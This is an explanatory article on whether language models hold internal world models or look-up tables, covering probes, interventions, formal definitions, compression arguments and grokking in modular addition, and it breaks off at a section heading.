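# World models and look-up tables inside language models

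## How language models are trained, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large ones behind chatbots are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (weights, or parameters) that an automatic training procedure sets. The training text describes cities, board games, planets and arithmetic, but the procedure scores the network only on how well it predicts text. Researchers disagree about what a network contains once it predicts well. It may contain a *world model*, an internal representation that corresponds in structure to some part of the world and that the network uses to produce its output. Or it may contain something closer to a *look-up table*, a store of separate input-output pairs with no rule connecting them. It may also contain a mixture of the two, and the answer may differ between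 subjects such as street maps and arithmetic.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model trains on the sentence "Chad lies south of Libya.", a small program cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word might be one token and the full stop another. During training the network receives "Chad lies south of" and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If it gives "Libya" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3 bits. With a probability of 0.8, the penalty would be only 0.3 bits. The training procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It does the same at every other position in the sentence, and then for the next sentence. No step refers to Africa or to compass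 directions. Meta trained Llama-2, a family of models with downloadable weights, on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023).

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. This list is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. A layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so information about "Chad" can reach the position of "of". The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

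A token's *activations* at a given layer are the numbers the network computes for it there. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the text. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, each token has between 4,096 and 8,192 activations per layer. If the network has anything like a map of Africa, traces of it should appear in these numbers when the text mentions Chad.

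### A table and a rule

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the two extremes in full. Suppose a program must list the squares where the next mark may go, given the moves so far. One programmer stores the answer for every possible sequence of moves, finished or unfinished. The table has 549,946 entries, counting the empty sequence, so it fits easily on a laptop, and its answers are always correct. Another programmer codes the rules: players alternate, a mark goes on an empty square, and play stops when there are three in a line or the board is full. This takes perhaps a dozen lines of code.

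Nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers on the ordinary game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use such a table in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* as their example of a system with perfect accuracy that it would be unhelpful to credit with a "model" of the game. If the board grows to four squares by four, the table has no entry for any game that touches a new square, whereas the second programmer needs to change only a number or two.

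Some programs fall between a look-up table and the full rules. The 549,946 sequences lead to only 5,478 different positions, so a programmer could save space by storing one answer per position. That program would need a step that turns moves into a position, and this step is already part of the rules. The programmer could also use *heuristics*, partial rules that give the right answer on some inputs and a wrong answer or none on others. For example, "any square absent from the last four moves is free" works for the first five moves of every game and then begins to fail. A large enough collection of heuristics, each correcting errors made by others, could get almost every game right without containing the actual rules.

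Chris_Leong (2023) asked *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?* on the forum LessWrong, and the commenter jacob_cannell described the same choice in geography, using the question "What country is south of Chad?" A network could store a separate answer to each such question. Or it could convert country names into coordinates, treat "south of" as a shift in those coordinates, and convert the result back into a name. The same coordinates would serve every question about direction, so they compress the training data better. Another commenter, ChristianKl, replied that this is a reason for language models to develop world models but does not prove that any given model uses one to answer. Finding out whether a model does so requires experiments on the network itself.

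### Reading activations and changing them

The commonest instrument is the *linear probe*, a linear function that researchers fit to activations in order to predict a quantity they already know. Gurnee and Tegmark's procedure is typical. They ran thousands of place names through a model and saved the activations at the last token of each name, which gave them, for each layer, a matrix A with one row per place. A second matrix, Y, held the true latitudes and longitudes. They then looked for the matrix of weights W that makes

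‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the error of the prediction. The second discourages large weights, which would let the probe fit accidents of the sample, and λ sets how strongly. To use the probe on "Chad", one multiplies the activations at that token by W and gets two numbers, which ought to be near 15 degrees north and 19 degrees east. The test that counts is on held-out data, place names that played no part in the fitting.

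Researchers keep the probe simple because they train it on the right answers, and a powerful probe may learn to compute those answers itself. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains this in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). If the activations were merely a compressed copy of the moves in a game, a strong enough nonlinear probe could learn to work out the board from them, and researchers would wrongly credit the network with the probe's calculation. A linear probe can only form weighted sums, which limits what it can work out itself. As a further check, researchers fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights, where any success must come from the input or the probe.

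A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. Place names from the same region tend to occur near the same words, so a model that tracks those words might encode Chad's latitude as a by-product, yet still produce "Libya" from a stored phrase.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter changes an activation while the network is running, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the running example, the experimenter would change the activations at "Chad" until the probe's output gave the coordinates of Botswana. If the network computes its answer from coordinates, "Zambia" should become more probable after "south of" and "Libya" less. If the probabilities don't change, the latitude was present in the activations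 but the network didn't use it to answer.

In *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture to a summer course on brains, minds and machines, Andreas (2024) described editing a model's representation of "Sundar Pichai". His group subtracted the component for running Google and added one for running Apple, and the model went on to write about Pichai as an Apple executive. In one small model this worked even though typing "Sundar Pichai works for Apple" into the prompt did not. But the text sometimes made Pichai a vice president, and since the group had not edited the representation of Google, Andreas expected that a question about Google's chief executive would still bring up Pichai. So an intervention can show that one piece of a representation affects the output without showing how consistent the pieces are with one another.

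### The positions

The idea of a small model of reality inside a thinking system is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a hand-built model to answer questions about blocks on a table. Such models did not scale up to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected the whole approach. Neural networks revived the idea in a different form. Developers do not write a world model into a language model, so researchers have to investigate whether it contains one.

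The best-known sceptical argument, made by Bender and Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke, which concern things outside language. A model's training data contain only the expressions, which they call form, so they conclude that it has no way to learn the relation. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and becomes good at predicting one islander's replies to the other. It can manage small talk but fails when an islander asks how to build a weapon from sticks to fend off a bear, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Bender and Koller argue that more text would not solve the problem, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus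 would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took the argument further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot", and write that its text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot comparison "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) both published updates on it in 2026.

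These are two separate claims. If meaning requires a link to intents outside language, then finding accurate coordinates for Chad inside a network would not refute Bender and Koller, who already grant that networks pick up some reflection of meaning. But probes and interventions can provide direct evidence about the claim concerning models of the world. The octopus's failure with the bear has also proved a poor forecast. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a plea for help against a bear, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Present chatbots handle such requests well, and *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, observes that language models have turned out far more grounded than early critics expected. But good answers alone do not show whether a model is using a rule or a very large table.

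Researchers who report internal models start from that gap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ask whether networks merely memorise "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations that reflects no causal model of the process that produced the text. They claim to have found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise claim to have found latitudes, longitudes and dates in Llama-2, though they call these "basic ingredients of a world model" and say they do not amount to a dynamic causal one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, replied in *muddles about models* that correlations with location are no substitute for a map. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has gone much further than either paper. In remarks quoted by Mitchell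 (2025) in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network learning to predict it acquires a compressed and usable representation of people and their motives as well as of things.

A third group thinks that networks mostly collect heuristics. Quanta Magazine reports that today's systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models, meaning many disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another. Mitchell is more guarded, judging that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still lacking, and that large bags of heuristics may explain the results even in narrow domains such as board games. She guesses that people form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that a network with an enormous number of parameters has less need for them because it can store far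 more specialized rules than a person could learn.

Andreas concludes that language models produce rudimentary representations of situations for some tasks, some of the time, and that their internal computation is probably a mix of surface heuristics and deeper structure. Part of his evidence comes from replacing a model's computation with a simple linear approximation. The approximation reproduced the model's answers well for the comparative forms of adjectives and the largest cities of countries. It failed for the chief executives of companies and the parents of famous people, even though the model often answered those questions correctly. If he is right, the question of whether language models have world models has to be asked separately for each domain.

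### Unfamiliar inputs

The dispute matters in practice because it bears on whether a model that performs well will also do so on inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike its training examples. Ordinary tests seldom show this, because their questions usually come from the same source as the training data, where a complete look-up table scores as well as a rule. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think the crucial question in the debate is often how likely a model is to succeed beyond the test distribution.

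Older systems show that a high score can be misleading. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but its builders noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because malignant lesions in their data had more often been photographed beside one. Another network played the video game Breakout skilfully, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions through Manhattan but did badly once researchers had blocked 1% of the streets.

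Mitchell wrote in early 2025 that large language models were much less brittle than those earlier networks but still showed some brittleness. Broader training data could explain part of the improvement, since a network trained on more cases encounters fewer unfamiliar inputs. A user can't tell from correct answers alone how much of a model's success comes from this broader coverage. Researchers who want to look inside a model need access to its activations, which outsiders normally have only if they trained the model themselves or can download its weights. Most of the published evidence therefore comes from networks much smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026.

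## What would count as a world model

A researcher who says a network has a world model may mean that its activations contain something like a map, or only that its outputs respect the rules of some domain. Li and colleagues wrote a definition that concerns the inside of a network, after watching heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that concerns only outputs. A system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

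### Two routes to one description

Li and colleagues' definition starts with a world, W, which can be anything that has states, such as a living room, a game board or the people who write product reviews. An observation function, α, turns a state of the world into an input for the network. For a language model, α includes everything that leads from the world to a text, including the writer's mood and spelling. Nobody could write α as a formula, but the definition doesn't require it. The network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. Cutting it at one layer splits it into f1, which turns the input into that layer's activations Z, and f2, which turns those activations into the output. In symbols, f = f2∘f1, where the circle means that f1 acts first.

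The world model M is a simplified description of the world. A function φ1 gives the correct description for each state of the world. Another function, g, gives a description for each set of activations, as a probe does. The layer contains the world model if

φ1 = g∘f1∘α.

The left side maps the world directly to its description. On the right side, the world produces a text, the lower layers process it, and g maps the resulting activations to a description. The two descriptions must be the same.

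The paper's example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons (a single number among the activations) matched the best systems of the time at tracking how favourable a review was. Here W is the world of reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, and M is the writer's sentiment. A person who labels the review as positive or negative supplies φ1, and g picks out the one neuron.

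Without further limits on the definition, every network would contain a world model, because someone could choose any g, call its output a description of the world, and define φ1 to match. Li and colleagues therefore require φ1 and g to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses beforehand. Usually g is a linear function or the value of one neuron. The requirement on φ1 may be only that a person can understand the description, which they concede is vague. In practice, they do not expect the two routes to agree exactly. They take approximate agreement as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, and heuristics may explain the rest.

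### Learned, emergent, causal and local

Even with simple functions, a network can meet the definition for uninteresting reasons, and most of the added conditions exclude one such reason each.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. This condition excludes cases where the input already contained the model. Suppose a network receives a game of tic-tac-toe as 81 numbers, one for each combination of turn and square, with a 1 for every move made and 0 elsewhere. Crosses move on the odd turns, so adding up the five numbers for the centre square on odd turns gives 1 if the centre holds a cross and 0 if it doesn't. That sum is a linear function of the input. A linear probe that found the crosses in the network's activations would therefore show only that the network had kept information that a linear probe could already read from the input.

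The same thing can happen less obviously with physical systems. According to a theorem by Floris Takens, under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity contain a complete, though distorted, picture of a system with n variables. A swinging pendulum has two variables, its angle and its speed, so five readings of the angle are generally enough. A network that predicts the next reading might seem to have discovered speed when its input already contained that information. Li and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the latitudes in Llama-2, since counts of which words occur together already contain some geographic information.

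Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output. They do not mean that it appears suddenly during training, which is how many researchers use the word. If researchers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, they will find sentiment in its later layers, because the task requires it. The network that Radford and colleagues studied, by contrast, only had to produce the next character, which by itself reveals almost nothing about the writer's opinion.

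Neither condition requires the model to affect the network's output. Half of a layer's activations might contain an excellent map while f2 used only the other half. The *causal* condition excludes this case and has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the model is causally complete, meaning that M alone determines the output, so some function φ2 satisfies φ2∘g = f2. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small networks that do clock arithmetic but unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. In the weak version, M only has to determine one aspect of the output, which the researcher picks with a function h, so that φ2∘g = h∘f2. That aspect must vary between outputs, because M would trivially determine a constant.

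The sentiment neuron has only the weaker kind of causal role. When Radford and colleagues held it at zero, the network wrote reviews that human judges rated negative, and when they held it at one, the judges rated the reviews positive. The neuron did not determine the next character. A 2019 paper by Donnelly and Roegiest questioned how much it contributes to prediction, though Li and colleagues find the results unclear. Causal roles are harder to test in transformers, because several layers may read and update the same information in the residual stream. Changing that information at only one layer may have little effect even if the network uses it.

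A *local* world model satisfies the definition for only some states of the world. This condition relaxes the definition rather than excluding a trivial case, but it also guards against unjustified generalisation. If a language model tracks objects in stories from one narrow domain, we can't infer how it treats other text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

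### Recovering the valid sequences

The definition by Vafa and colleagues can be applied without access to activations. They assume the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of tokens, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. Tic-tac-toe fits this description, with positions as states and the nine squares as tokens. Impossible moves lead to a reject state, which no later move can leave. A sequence is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

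A generative model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it, one after another, more than some small probability ε. The threshold is necessary because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. For a state q, let L_W(q) be the set of valid continuations. For a history s, let L_m(s) be the set that the model accepts. The model recovers the world if

L_W(q) = L_m(s)

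for every state q and every history s that leads to it. In other words, the model must accept all the valid sequences and no others.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the world exactly when, after every possible history, it accepts all the valid next tokens and only those. Earlier researchers used a similar idea to test networks on chess and Othello, counting how often the top prediction was a legal move. But the proof applies only to perfect prediction, and a model that is nearly perfect at choosing the next token can still be far from recovering the world.

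"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into any of seven columns that isn't full, and they continue until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A program that gives each column a probability of one seventh, regardless of the moves so far, contains no information about the board. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a position consists of seven heights between 0 and 1,000, so there are 1,001⁷ positions. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of them, or about 99.3%, and in those positions any move the program makes is valid. With the usual six rows, the figure would be only 34%, and the program's defect would be much easier to notice.

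Counting legal moves fails here because different positions usually allow the same next move, so one has to look further ahead to tell them apart. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that any two states in an automaton without redundant states differ in at least one valid continuation. The *Myhill-Nerode boundary* between two states is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state and invalid from the second, but would be valid from both without their last token.

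On the six-row board, all seven columns are open after both 2-2-2-2 and 1-1-1-1. But column 1 has six free places after 2-2-2-2 and two after 1-1-1-1, so the continuation 1-1-1 is valid only after 2-2-2-2. That continuation belongs to the boundary between the two histories, as does 1-3-1-1. On the board with 1,000 rows, the shortest continuation in the boundary between the same two histories has 997 moves, and no test of the next move could reveal the difference.

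### Sequence compression and sequence distinction

Vafa and colleagues use these boundaries to define two scores. They pick two states, find a history that leads to each, and compare the true boundary with the one implied by the continuations the model accepts. *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model handles correctly, accepting each continuation after the first history but not after the second. *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's own boundary that really distinguishes the two states.

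For the *sequence distinction score*, the two histories lead to different states, and the researchers report both precision and recall. For the *sequence compression score*, the two histories lead to the same state. In cumulative Connect-4, for instance, playing 1-2 or 2-1 fills the columns to the same heights, so the same moves are possible afterwards, and the model should accept the same continuations after both histories. A pair scores 1 if the model does this and 0 if it doesn't, and the sequence compression score is the average over many pairs.

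Neither score is sufficient alone. The program that plays at random treats all histories alike, so its sequence compression score is perfect, but it never distinguishes any two positions, so its boundary recall is zero. A program that has stored a few thousand complete games, and accepts only moves that continue one of them, can treat identical positions as different. The sequences 1-2 and 2-1 lead to the same position, but the program may have seen different moves follow them, so it accepts different continuations. In Manhattan, networks that nearly always proposed a legal turn did badly on these scores.

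### A perfect table and an unreliable map

A complete look-up table for tic-tac-toe recovers the game under the behavioural definition. It lists the valid moves after every history, so both its scores are perfect, even though it doesn't record which histories lead to the same position.

The definition of Li and colleagues excludes the table only if researchers interpret "simple" strictly. If the program has one switch for each entry and turns on the switch that matches the moves so far, a linear probe with separate weights for each switch could give the correct board every time. But the probe would itself be a table, with one board for every entry. Fitting the probe on half the histories and testing it on the other half would expose this, because the probe would have no information about the switches for the histories it hadn't seen.

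The two definitions are related, because if a system recovers an automaton exactly, some function from its internal state to the state of the world must exist. The internal state determines which continuations the system accepts, and by the Myhill-Nerode theorem those continuations determine the state of the world. The behavioural definition does not require that function to be simple, and a table and a compact model differ in how simple it is. A table of whole histories can also succeed only if the number of histories is finite. A taxi can go round a block any number of times, so a system that handled routes of every length would have to treat many of them alike.

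A network may also contain a good map and use it badly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan inside one of the networks that Vafa and colleagues had judged to be very far from recovering the streets. The paper treats learning the structure of an environment and navigating it reliably as separate achievements. If that is right, a poor sequence compression score shows that a model's outputs are incoherent, but not that it lacks a map. The outputs matter more to someone who wants directions, but a researcher who wants to know why the directions fail, or whether a small change to the network might repair them, has to know whether the map is there.

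### States and what follows from them

Li and colleagues require a network to represent the current state of the world, and leave to future research whether it can work out the results of actions. Many researchers use "world model" in a stronger sense. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, the term normally covers both the state of an environment and the effect of each action on it. This is close to Craik's original idea. According to Quanta Magazine, the leading AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio regard such models as essential.

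Andreas compares three models of the solar system. The first is a printed map that shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the sun. Anyone with the map can work out how much farther away Saturn is than Mercury, and can answer many similar questions, even though the map doesn't store each answer. The map doesn't show where Saturn will be in three weeks. The second model is an orrery, a clockwork model with a crank that moves the planets forward in time. One can use it to predict eclipses and alignments, but the actual orbits are built into its gears. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, one would have to take it apart and recalculate the orbits. The third is a computer simulation of gravity, which one could use to answer that question too, but it requires much more computation and a much more complicated set-up.

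For Andreas, then, being a model is a matter of degree that depends on which questions a representation can answer and how much work the user has to do outside it. In 2024 he placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way, and thought they might do better with tools or room to write out intermediate steps. He also used the map comparison to explain why his edit to a model's information about Sundar Pichai's employer left its representation of Google unchanged. He likened the edit to ripping a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else, which gives no reason to expect the rest of the map to adjust.

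Li and colleagues' definition covers what Andreas would call a map. The automaton of Vafa and colleagues is harder to classify. It specifies how every token changes the state, so a system that recovers it must account for the consequences of each move. But the system could do this one move at a time, without making the comparisons between possible futures that planning requires.

### Correspondences that a system uses

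Philosophers faced a similar problem before language models existed. According to one family of theories, a mental representation is about something because the two share a structure, meaning that internal items can be matched to external ones so that the relations among the internal items mirror those among the external ones. The usual example is place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that become active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and some models of route planning suggest that rats use this pattern to find short paths.

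But correspondences of this kind, which philosophers call isomorphisms when they are exact, are extremely easy to find. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that an isomorphism can help determine what a representation is about only if the system uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (*Mind & Language*), applies this requirement to networks and separates it into two parts.

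One part is *causal sensitivity*, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relations. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and one could find a way to match their shades to some pattern in the surroundings, but this match explains nothing because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The other part is *success relevance*, which means that the system does better at its task when the correspondence is closer. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its activity patterns, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches flies.

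Causal sensitivity is close to Li and colleagues' causal condition, but Williams wants evidence about relations between activations, not only about single activations. His best example is an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models name capital cities. They found that a model produced "Warsaw" for Poland by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing China or Somalia, "Beijing" or "Mogadishu" became more likely. In 37% of cases the vector had no effect. Williams speculates that the model works with the offset between a country and its capital, which would make that relation causally effective.

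Success relevance is harder to show, because a language model might be using a different correspondence from the one the researchers have in mind. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models had more similar activations for the names of similar colours. But the words that occur near "turquoise" and "navy" also reflect how the colours are related. So a network might use only the statistics of these words and still have activations that line up with colours.

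Williams suggests testing whether a network relies on facts about the world or on the statistics of text by altering the geometry of a layer in two ways, once to match the facts more closely and once to match the statistics more closely. If the network relies on the facts, the first alteration should improve its performance more than the second in at least one layer. The test works only where the facts and the statistics differ. Capital cities might be suitable, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". The most similar experiment that Williams found altered only how closely the layer matched real geography, so it couldn't show whether the network was using the facts or the statistics.

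Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard and keep writing "Warsaw". A language model that also answers "Warsaw" names the wrong capital but correctly predicts what people write. Williams argues that the model's training determines which standard applies. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when its continuation is probable, whereas human raters can reward a chatbot for being correct. Even a model trained only to predict text might rely on the facts. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, it might first compute the true capital and then give a different answer. Williams concludes that training on text alone does not rule out representations of the world, and that researchers need experiments to find out which models have them.

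*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) makes compression part of the definition of understanding. Under this definition, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the cases and predicts them much better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, and pure memorisation doesn't count as any degree of it. The tic-tac-toe table predicts every valid move but is no shorter than the list of cases, so it would not count as understanding anything about the game. Freeborn warns that people often confuse whether a language model understands language with whether that understanding extends to the world the language describes.

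## Why training can end in storage, in a rule, or in between

A language model cannot contain a table of whole prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the 2 trillion tokens of Llama-2's training text. A model that handles new prompts must therefore work with smaller pieces. It is still an open question which pieces it stores and which it produces from a rule.

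In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and gives the next line. Anyone talking to it would think it intelligent, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the people who compiled the table had done all the thinking. Freeborn records that sceptics call language models "blockheads", comparing them with this machine. Block only needed the machine to be logically possible, but a real network has a limited number of weights, so one can compare how many a table would use with how many a rule would use.

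### The length of a rule plus its exceptions

The minimum description length principle, which the engineer Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, puts both prices in bits. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data for somebody who already has H. A longer hypothesis is worth having if each extra bit saves more than one bit in the second term.

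Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours: after 112 comes 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A complete table holds the answers for 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. At log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits per answer, it takes about 87,000 bits. The formula (a+b)%113, in a programming language where % means "remainder", generates every answer and has nine characters, which take 72 bits at eight bits each. A table with only 11 entries is already longer than that. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a table of the data achieves no compression. It leaves no errors to encode, but the table itself is as large as the original data.

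The English past tense needs a rule and a list. Suppose there are 5,000 verbs, 200 of them irregular, and spelling out a past form takes 20 bits. A full table takes 100,000 bits. A short rule ("add -ed") and a list of 200 exceptions take about 6,500 bits, because each exception needs about 12 bits to identify the verb and 20 to give its form. Partial rules, such as the pattern shared by sing–sang and ring–rang, would shorten the list further, but "went" would have to stay on it because no rule derives it from "go".

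No useful rule predicts people's birthdays, even from their names or professions. Each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a thousand take about 8,500. Those bits can go in H, as a stored list, or in L(D|H), as data that H doesn't predict. If each birthday appears once in the data, the total is the same either way. If a birthday appears twice, storing it saves 8.5 bits.

The same arithmetic applies to irregular verbs. If a program with only the "-ed" rule needs 10 extra bits to encode each "went", and storing the exception takes 32 bits, then storing it saves space once "went" has appeared four times. The shortest description of a large text will therefore contain rules and many stored items, mostly common ones.

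### Prediction as compression

The penalty that training lowers is also the length, in bits, of a code for the text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, turned language models into file compressors with arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the final interval equals the probability the model gave to the whole text. A decoder that runs the same model can recover the text from any number inside the interval, and writing such a number takes about −log₂(width) bits. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 leave an interval 0.125 wide, which takes about three bits. If training raises the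 probability of "Libya" after "Chad lies south of" from 0.2 to 0.8, the compressed file becomes two bits shorter.

Lower loss thus means a shorter code, an equivalence that *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. But the loss is only the second term, L(D|H). Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file to 8.3% of their size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. With the model's weights included, at two bytes per parameter, the result was about 140 times as large as the original text. A network with 3.2 million parameters compressed the file to 17.0%, or 17.7% with its weights included. For each amount of data there was a best model size, beyond which the extra weights took up more space than they saved.

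Ordinary training has no such penalty. Developers fix the number of weights beforehand, and the network can use them for rules or stored cases. If a table and a formula give the same probabilities, they have the same loss and produce the same compressed file.

The total code length doesn't reveal what a model has learned either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary text and pictures with configuration files full of random-looking access keys and hashes (scrambled fingerprints of data). The configuration files take many bits to encode, but a model that trains on them learns almost nothing it could use elsewhere. The paper therefore takes the shortest code that a learner with limited computing power can find and splits it into two parts. The bits that describe the model measure learnable structure, which the paper calls *epiplexity*. The remaining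 bits measure what that learner cannot predict. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss.

### From a table to a rule

Modular addition is the best-studied case of a network that first stores answers and later computes them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums and tested it on the others. It soon got all the training sums right but still failed on the test sums. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this delayed generalisation, called it *grokking*.

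By the end of training, the network was doing trigonometry. It placed each number on a circle, at an angle of wa for the number a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Its embeddings supplied the sine and cosine of this angle. The attention and feed-forward parts then combined the two numbers, using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

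For every possible answer c, the last step computed cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. On a single circle, the nearest wrong answer scores almost as high, at about 0.998. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others, so the network added the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's feed-forward activations. They found ten directions in those activations that carried the sines and cosines for the five frequencies. The network did worse than random guessing without these directions, but its loss fell by half when they removed everything else, so the rest of the activations were slightly harmful to its performance.

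They also tracked the two mechanisms through training, using two measures. The first was the loss on the training sums with the five frequencies deleted from the output, which stays low as long as the network can rely on stored answers. The second was the loss with only those frequencies left in. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers and didn't use the frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism grew, although accuracy on the test sums barely changed. The test loss didn't drop suddenly until the network lost its stored answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. So for thousands of epochs, the network contained a partly built rule that didn't show in its test results because the stored answers interfered with it.

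DeMoss and colleagues measured the size of what such a network had learned. They rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler ones, as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, and then compressed the result. Compressing the raw weights doesn't work, because most of their digits are noise from the random starting values and the training procedure. In networks trained with regularisation (any device that discourages complicated solutions), the compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. In networks without regularisation, the size stayed large and the networks never generalised. The method gives only an upper limit on complexity, so the fall shows that the networks became simpler, but not that they came anywhere near the 72-bit formula.

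Even perfect accuracy on the test sums does not show which rule a network has learned. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn modular addition in at least two ways. One, which they named "Clock", is the algorithm above. The other, "Pizza", also arranges the numbers in circles but combines them differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. All of these networks had trained only on modular sums, so the findings do not show how language models add ordinary numbers.

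### Why the rule replaces the table

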